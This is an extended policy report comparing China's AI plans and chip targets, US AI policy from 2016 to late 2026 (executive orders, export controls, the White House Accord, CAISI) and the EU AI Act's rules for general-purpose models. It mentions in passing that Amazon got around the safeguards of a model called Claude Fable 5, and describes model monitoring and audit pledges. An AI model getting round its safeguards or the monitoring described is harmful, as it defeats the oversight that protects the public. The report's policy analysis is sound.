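The plan also called for a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess the safety of AI systems by 2025. MERICS records rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and July 2023 rules on generative AI that required public chatbots to pass a government review. The government has been slower to pass a broader AI law. In July 2026 the state planning commission still listed faster legislation among its tasks for the next five years, according to *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026) from the Hong Kong news service etnet.

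### What the AI Plus percentages measure

In March 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared, the government proposed an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025, the State Council issued detailed guidelines covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They call for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and society".

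A terminal can be a phone, car, robot or watch with AI built in, and an agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user. The opinions don't specify 70 per cent of what. Geopolitechs takes the figure to mean 70 per cent of people, while *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) takes the 2030 figure to mean applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy. These goals are very different, because millions of people can buy a new phone in a year without any factory changing its methods.

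Chinese officials have since published several figures, and the target looks met or badly missed depending on which one a reader picks:

- The planning commission reports that AI has reached more than 80 per cent "penetration" in key industries.
- The industry ministry reports that a little over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers have adopted AI. It counts those with a yearly turnover of at least 20 million yuan.
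- More than 700 million people, over half the population, use generative AI, according to Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026).
- The commission expects phones and computers with built-in AI to outsell those without it for the first time in 2026, according to Global Times' *More than 30% of China's large industrial enterprises have adopted AI* (2026).

The 80 and 30 per cent figures could both be right if the commission counts an industry as reached once some of its firms use AI. The ministry's figure is more useful because it has a clear denominator, although a firm that uses AI in one small office may still count. The ministry doesn't seem to update this figure much. Officials gave it as more than 30 per cent for the end of 2025, again in July 2026, and again in the autumn or winter, in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion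 yuan* (2026).

Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for MERICS, regards the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where Beijing wants them to focus. Ministries and provinces set the working targets. In January 2026, for example, eight government departments called for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models by 2027. They also called for 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications, according to Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026). Datasets are easy to count but of little use if factories don't use them. Arcesati would rather measure output per worker in each industry. That would show whether AI had made a difference, though the results would take longer to appear and be harder for officials to influence.

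Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubted in September 2025 that China would meet the 90 per cent goal. The government was repeating its "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, in which Beijing signalled what it wanted and local governments and private investors paid for it. That policy had worked partly because the technology for mobile payments and food delivery already existed, so companies only needed money to expand. A hospital, however, may need years to fit AI to medical routines and regulations. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had also fallen by nearly half in early 2025, and in the second quarter it was at its lowest in a decade.

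Investment has since recovered. Global Times' report on generative AI puts investment in Chinese AI at about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 182 per cent of the 2025 total. These figures may cover more than venture capital, but a shortage of funds no longer looks like the main obstacle. Singer's point about hospitals remains more convincing, and it is consistent with the ministry's figure for manufacturers, which has changed slowly.

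### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's government adopts a new general national plan every five years. The plan for 2021 to 2025 came out before ChatGPT and before the United States restricted chip exports. In DigiChina's collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted six mentions of AI in that plan and 52 in its successor, which the government adopted in March 2026. The new plan calls for national computing clusters, large collections of training data and wider use of AI across industry.

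The government regulated chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release and launched AI Plus halfway through the old five-year plan. The long-range documents therefore constrain Beijing less than their dates suggest. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that five-year plans have long since become high-level guidance. China, for instance, added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in the last five years, far more than planners had foreseen. The new plan is also meant to correct mistakes in the old one. It gives the central government more say over where data centres go, and encourages organisations to rent computing from large providers instead of running small centres of their own.

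It also calls for "trigger-based regulation", which sounds like the triggers used in adaptive planning. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says Chinese regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. In practice, they often wait until the problems are widespread and politically important. Dutch planners, by contrast, work out beforehand how much sea level rise would require new pumps. The Chinese method leaves more room for judgement, but companies can't know what will make regulators intervene. Zhang notes that sudden interventions have frightened investors before.

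### The record of Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025 was a ten-year plan, launched in 2015, that covered ten advanced industries, including robots, aircraft, electric cars and computer chips. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. Officials largely stopped using the name around 2019, after the American government attacked the plan in a trade dispute, but they kept most of the policies.

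The plan's greatest success was in electric cars. An accompanying technical roadmap set a target for Chinese brands to sell 3 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars a year by 2025. Total sales, including foreign brands such as Tesla, passed 12 million in 2024. The plan was only partly responsible, because subsidies for electric cars began years before it.

China did worse where a few foreign companies held the key technology. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company. Domestic firms had less than half of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited in Mint's *Huawei's Plan to Become China's Nvidia*. Some of the money was lost. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company backed by local government, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan but collapsed by 2021 without selling a chip.

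These results resemble those of the French nuclear programme. Planning worked best when engineers could start from a known technology and improve it through mass production. Chinese firms could do this with batteries and solar panels, where many companies competed and officials could let the weaker ones fail. Advanced chips depend on machines that only a handful of companies can make, and local government money could not replace the knowledge needed to build them.

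### How much DeepSeek owes to the plans

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best at reasoning tasks. Liang Wenfeng had founded the company less than two years earlier with money from his hedge fund, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. China set up its large state funds for AI in the month of R1's release or later, so R1 can't be a result of them.

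Other leading developers also grew mostly from private investment. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had spent heavily on AI well before the state set its 2017 targets. One exception is Zhipu, which came out of a research group at Tsinghua, a state university. State universities also trained many of the engineers private companies hired, though the state was funding that training long before the AI plans. The plans probably helped by making AI a respectable field for local governments and investors to support, but it is hard to find a decision in them that produced DeepSeek.

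The state's influence has grown since then, mainly through chips and public contracts. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in DigiChina's collection that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Sun thinks such incentives align companies with national goals before anyone orders them to comply. He gives a commercial explanation for DeepSeek's decision to release its models for anyone to use, arguing that a company short of computing power can reasonably give its models away and compete on efficiency. DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers to adapt its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

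### What export controls did to the chip targets

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. Before the restrictions, the American company Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market in China, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). By 2025 it had 55 per cent, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). In 2026 Huang confirmed that its share had fallen to zero.

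Beijing had long wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the controls gave them little choice. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in 2026 that even a less advanced chip was better than constant uncertainty about whether Americans would sell one. The government now agrees so strongly that it turns away some American chips. Kok and colleagues report that it withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 processors waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Morgan Stanley expects domestic firms to have 86 per cent of the market by 2030.

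Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market is a poor measure of success, because it would reach 100 per cent if China had only a few chips and made them all itself. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. In September 2026 the leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly to run the finished models. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei raised the price of one of its main AI chips by 60 per cent.

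Chinese companies made up for part of the shortage by renting computers abroad, which supplied roughly 30 per cent of their AI computing power. New American rules cut off much of this supply on 19 November 2026 by requiring foreign data centres to get a licence before providing significant computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent's president said the loss could delay a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might build fewer data centres than planned. Before the rules, an American think tank had expected the computing power available to Chinese firms abroad to nearly triple in 2027.

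In their January 2026 plan, the eight departments promised a "secure and reliable" supply of core AI technology by 2027. China may be able to say it has met this goal, since its companies will by then buy most of their new chips at home. But the 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership, which would require chips as good as Nvidia's in much larger numbers. US export controls have sped up the move to domestic suppliers but made it harder for Chinese developers to match the best American models. No Chinese ministry controlled these decisions, which companies and officials in Washington could change within a few weeks.

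### Whether general AI is the goal

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China's leaders want general AI and are using the spread of ordinary applications to help fund and justify it. It first cites the 2017 plan, which listed "general artificial intelligence" theory among its research subjects. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute to develop machines with people's core cognitive abilities. Beijing published measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in 2025 Shanghai published a programme that divided the subject into branches. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leadership, that China should "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

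*Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, also means general-purpose AI, as the writer Johanna Costigan explains in DigiChina's collection. Anhui and Inner Mongolia both held contests for "general AI" applications, but they may only have wanted businesses to use chatbots. The Beijing institute is stronger evidence of interest in AGI, because it aims to copy the core abilities of the human mind.

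The case that China is planning for general AI is weakest in the most important documents. Xi didn't use the term "AGI" in the 2018 speech that Jamestown treats as a turning point. The term also doesn't appear in Geopolitechs' translation of the AI Plus opinions, though Jamestown reads the opinions as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. The opinions set targets for devices and agents, and a country could meet them with AI that falls well short of general AI.

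The 15th Five-Year Plan, which appeared after Jamestown's analysis, uses the term, but only to encourage exploring "development pathways" towards it. The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it. Costigan concludes that Beijing regards general AI as worth researching but doesn't want companies to stake everything on it. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen (2026) calls the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Bai Chong-En, an economist who sits on China's top political advisory body, wants continued investment in large models but considers finding good uses for them more important, according to People's Daily's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026). In October 2026 the State Council again called for practical applications to drive innovation.

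Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has called general AI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Liang has said he wants DeepSeek to create general AI. Jamestown treats such statements as signs of the state's direction, but executives in California make similar statements without instructions from the US government.

Published evidence suggests that Beijing funds general AI, among other things, but that it measures the spread of AI applications and expects officials to deliver it. That could change quickly and without much public notice, because the large computing clusters in the five-year plan can run factory software or train more powerful models. The government could start pursuing general AI in earnest without a new plan.

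## United States AI strategy under successive presidents

The US presidency has changed parties three times since the White House published its first AI research plan in October 2016. Most federal AI policy since then has consisted of executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies that the next president can revoke with a signature. Laws have lasted longer, but presidents have found ways to change what a law does without its being repealed.

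### From the 2016 plan to the Genesis Mission

The 2016 plan, written under Barack Obama, set seven priorities for public research, including AI safety and better ways for people to work with machines. It had no budget of its own. Donald Trump's officials kept all seven in 2019 and added partnerships with companies. Joe Biden's officials added cooperation with other countries in 2023. In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to favour AI in their research budgets. Biden never revoked it, probably because he did not object to it.

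Congress put much of this into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act created a coordinating office in the White House and a committee of outside advisers, and authorised research spending until 2025. Trump vetoed the defence bill that contained the act, for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, although FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* credits him with signing the act.

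Congress had also set up a National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In March 2021 the commission called for non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress adopted some of the commission's other proposals, but spending stayed far below this target. The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded a private think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to carry on its work.

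Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July 2023. In October he issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. His government also set up the AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department that tests models. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he issued his own order (reprinted by the legal database CounselStack), which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

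The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed to speed up AI development mainly by removing regulation. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). It uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research with AI, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

| Date | Step | Legal form | What became of it |
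|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Research plan | Government report | Updated in 2019 and 2023 |
| February 2019 | Order on American leadership in AI | Executive order | Biden left it in place |
| January 2021 | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Statute | Still law, but its spending authority ran only to 2025 |
| March 2021 | Report of the National Security Commission | Advice | Congress adopted parts of it |
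| August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | Statute with funding | Still law, but Trump changed how the money works |
| October 2022 | Chip export controls | Regulation | In force, after many revisions |
| October 2023 | Order on safe and trustworthy AI | Executive order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy document | Trump partly departed from it in June 2026 |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Executive order | Depends on yearly funding from Congress |
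| June 2026 | Order on frontier models | Executive order | Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it |
| September 2026 | Order renaming AI | Executive order | Leaves the legal definition alone |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | First deadlines on 31 December |

### The June order on frontier models

During its first year, Trump's second administration focused more on stopping AI rules than on writing them. The December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register) presents American leadership in AI as a matter of security and "dominance". Trump also had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

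This changed in April 2026, when a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the government's response would have required testing before release. A later draft asked companies for 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it after the industry objected. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks was among those who lobbied against the draft.

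The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
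4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may choose those partners together with the government.

The threshold in the second step resembles the triggers of adaptive planning, and it is better than Biden's in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do. Biden's depended on the amount of computation used in training, which has become a poor guide to what a model can do. But the new test is secret, so outsiders can't check it the way anyone can check whether a Dutch storm barrier meets its legal standard. They can't tell whether the agency has applied its threshold consistently or changed it without saying so.

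Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary AI testing framework and finished on 3 August, almost exactly on time. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that they disclosed neither the document nor the measures it uses. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

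### Export law as an emergency brake

The June order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed such a licence on Anthropic under a different law. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable and Mythos, and the company switched both models off for its customers.

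The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious use. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that the commerce secretary reserved the right to reconsider. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restriction the first major American use of export law on AI models rather than chips. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request.

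After this, sharing models under the June order seems less than fully voluntary. A company may decline to share a model, but the government can stop foreigners from using it, in the United States as well as abroad. That gives the government real influence over companies, with few rules about when to use it. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its AI. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use a role in choosing early users against companies it is in conflict with.

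### The Accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four layers of control in the one-page document. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

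The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the promises "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could be legally risky because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

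An order issued the same day requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits. It applies to letters, announcements and other non-statutory documents, but does not change older regulations and contracts. The 2020 act still provides the legal definition of AI, although officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of the new term for Congress to consider.

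The change is mostly in vocabulary, but a strategy for general AI needs different words for different levels of capability. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. The government now also uses the term for software such as spam filters. Officials who wanted a rule to take effect when superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, arrives would have to define that point some other way.

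### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is Trump's second AI "czar" this term, after Sacks. His three deputies come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and all already run or help run large organisations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group will look at risks to banking, energy, farming and water supplies, among others. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

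The Force has 120 days to report, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the Force may continue after that or pass its work to an agency. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her objection fairly describes the Force's legal position, since the president who created it can also dissolve it.

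The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force met the six companies and they agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone has audited a model.

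None of this legally binds the companies. The June order required federal agencies to write the testing framework, which developers can ignore. Companies must still obey export controls, ordinary criminal law and a growing number of state laws. Several states require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires audits.

Congress could replace the state laws with federal ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. A related proposal would override state rules on how companies build models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a later Congress to re-examine the evidence. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no bill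 in the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any that fail to pass by early January will lapse with the present Congress.

### Statutes and money

Laws, budgets and technical staff seem likely to outlast executive orders, and the 2020 act partly supports this. It has survived two changes of president, and its definition of AI still applies after Trump told his officials to stop using the term. But Trump's 2019 order has also survived, and the act could not make presidents use the office it created. In January 2025 the act's advisory committee was still asking for that office to be fully staffed.

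The CHIPS and Science Act had far more money behind it, including $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. Trump asked Congress to scrap the act in March 2025, but Congress kept it and a few months later raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent. The act worked as a commitment device because companies had by then signed contracts and begun building in many states, so members of both parties had something to lose. The government still changed the terms in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants that Intel had been due to receive under the act and a related programme.

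The same act also authorised large increases for scientific research, but most of that money never came. After Congress authorises a programme, it still has to appropriate the money, usually year by year. The factory subsidies had their money from the start, while the research agencies had to ask again every year, as MITI had to in Japan.

### Chip export controls

Export controls have lasted across administrations, though their terms have changed. The Commerce Department issues them under a 2018 law that gives it wide discretion, so presidents can keep, tighten or relax them without a new vote in Congress. The first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia continued to sell to China legally by slowing its chips' data exchange, until the department changed the criteria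 a year later.

In his last days in office, Biden extended licensing requirements to chip sales in most of the world. Trump's officials dropped that rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. They had also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit the earlier rules, but they allowed those sales again in July. In December Trump approved sales to China of the much faster H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

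Both parties have kept the goal of limiting China's access to computing power, but the rules have changed several times in a single year. Some revisions were necessary because Nvidia had designed chips to fit the letter of the rules. Others reversed decisions that were only months old. Congress may now take away some of the president's discretion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter controls into the annual defence bill.

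### The institute that changed its name

The AI Safety Institute is the best test of whether technical staff outlast an executive order, because the Biden order behind much of its work was revoked. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticised the earlier approach as regulation disguised as national security. The centre continued to test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated agreements they first made under Biden.

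The companies had their own reasons to keep cooperating. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its evaluators can test them in classified settings, which few outside auditors could offer. If a new government had closed CAISI, it would have had to build a similar unit when Mythos appeared.

The staff of the US centre for AI safety largely stayed, but they lost independence. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director after four days because White House officials distrusted his links to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. By November the centre again had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting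 to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Strategic Computing had similar turnover in the 1980s, though its directors stayed for more than a year on average.

In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to close, but it would protect the centre's findings only if it also required publication and limited the president's power to remove the director. Britain's Climate Change Committee is useful mainly because ministers can't stop it from publishing, and CAISI has no such protection.

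### Lost continuity or democratic correction

Critics think US AI policy has lost continuity since 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that the Accord closely resembles the promises Biden obtained three years earlier from many of the same firms. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that Biden's officials knew in 2023 that pledges would not be enough, which was why the order followed. On this view, the government is back at its first step after three years, while the models have become much more capable.

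Trump's supporters can reply that this is what elections are for. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on the day he took office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a continuation of the same policy of favouring innovation and treating security as part of staying ahead. Executive orders can also be issued quickly. Trump signed the June order within two months of the Mythos preview. Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, has not passed a comparable law in the three years since Biden's pledges.

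There is a strong case for the revocation itself as democratic correction. A president who campaigned against a policy should be able to end it, and Biden had set this one by executive order, which a successor can easily revoke. The order would also have needed revision by now because its threshold was based on training compute. It might not have prevented the incidents of 2026 either, since it required companies to report their tests but not to get government approval before release.

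The argument from speed is weaker. Trump revoked Biden's order quickly, but his government took 16 months to produce even a voluntary substitute. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the June order a notable departure for a government that had resisted such measures. The government had to improvise much of what followed. It learned of the weakness in Fable from Amazon and responded with an export ban that it withdrew 18 days later. If Trump had replaced the reporting duty in Biden's order with one he preferred, officials would have had a legal channel for such warnings from the start.

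Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new Congress will meet in January, shortly before the Force is due to report. It could turn the Accord's promises into law if Trump signed the bill or Congress overrode his veto.

### A Manhattan Project for general AI

Some people in Washington want the government to build general AI, or at least pay for it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Two months later Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, made a more detailed proposal in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the incoming president.

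According to the memo, China has at least two national programmes that openly aim at general AI, while the United States has none. The memo proposes several large programmes in parallel, on the grounds that the country can afford them because general AI depends less on hardware than the space race did. The first would be a computing cluster run by a general on a military base near Washington. For the longer term, the memo suggests a small team of strategists under the vice president and an infrastructure bank that lends to private builders.

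Schmidt himself soon raised an objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in March 2025. The paper argued that China would be more likely to sabotage an American attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence than to accept it, and that a huge data centre is hard to hide or defend. The memo had the same problem, because it called for plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AI systems while proposing to concentrate America's own effort at a site that rivals could target in the same way.

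It would also be hard to say when such a project had succeeded. The scientists of the 1940s knew what they had to build, and a single test showed that it worked. General AI has several competing definitions, and the memo's case for urgency rests partly on a forecast from the head of OpenAI that its "next level" would arrive in 2025. Ownership is different too, because the government owned the factories, the material and the bomb in the 1940s, while private companies now employ most of the leading AI researchers and own the best models. The memo lists "the nationalization issue" as still to be clarified, although a government could hardly start the project without settling it.

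A good argument for the proposal is that a government that can't examine the most capable models has to rely on what companies tell it, as the Fable episode clearly showed. But a larger and more independent CAISI would meet that need for much less money and without starting a race.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a result so far. Trump's order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its goal is scientific discovery, not general AI. The Manhattan Project is also a better precedent for speed than for planning over decades, since it took about three years, in wartime, with very little scrutiny from Congress. Its lasting results were the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear research under a civilian commission, and the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The government still owns both laboratories, and the Genesis Mission depends on laboratories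 like them.

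## The European Union's AI Act and the arrival of general-purpose models

The European Union's (EU's) AI Act is a statute that applies directly in all 27 member states. No single leader can revoke it the way Trump revoked Biden's order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021, when nearly all AI in use was narrow. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating the act, and they added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Commission can now enforce that chapter, but the original core of the act, its duties for "high-risk" systems, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

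### Rules based on purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the harm their use could do. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, would have to manage risks, check the training data, keep records and make sure that people could oversee the system. Chatbot providers would only have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine, and the proposal would add no requirements for most other software, such as spam filters.

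A system's class depended mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider described in the instructions and sales material. The Commission borrowed this approach from EU product safety law, where it works well because the purpose of a product such as a lift or a toy is clear. It suits narrow AI for the same reason, since a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants can be expected to know how customers will use it.

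GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to other companies since 2020, did not fit the proposal well because it could summarise contracts, write code or rank applicants, and OpenAI did not sell it for any one of these uses. A small firm that built recruitment software on GPT-3 would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would have been responsible for training data that only OpenAI had seen, while OpenAI might have had no duties under the proposal.

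Some risks also exist before anyone has chosen a use for a model. A model that understands complex software can find security flaws in it, whether or not the model's developer intended it to. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which manufacturers can fit to civilian or military planes.

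### How the legislators repaired the draft

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first tried to leave general-purpose systems out. Under a compromise draft of November 2021, selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the act. The position they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, instead extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Commission would first have to work out how to adapt the requirements. The Council was still trying to regulate these systems through their purpose, and a developer could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

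In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed rules for these models that did not depend on how customers planned to use them. Its text covered "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Developers of both large and small models would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and register each model before releasing it.

In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to publish standard descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the act should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. They also had companies to protect, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had just raised large sums to compete with OpenAI. The dispute threatened the whole act, because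 European elections were due the following June.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have light duties, and developers of models above a threshold based on computing power would have stricter ones. Probably only a few models, such as GPT-4, exceeded the threshold at the time, and none was European, which made it easier for France and Germany to accept.

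### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks.

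Under the act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There was no agreed test for this in 2023, so the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

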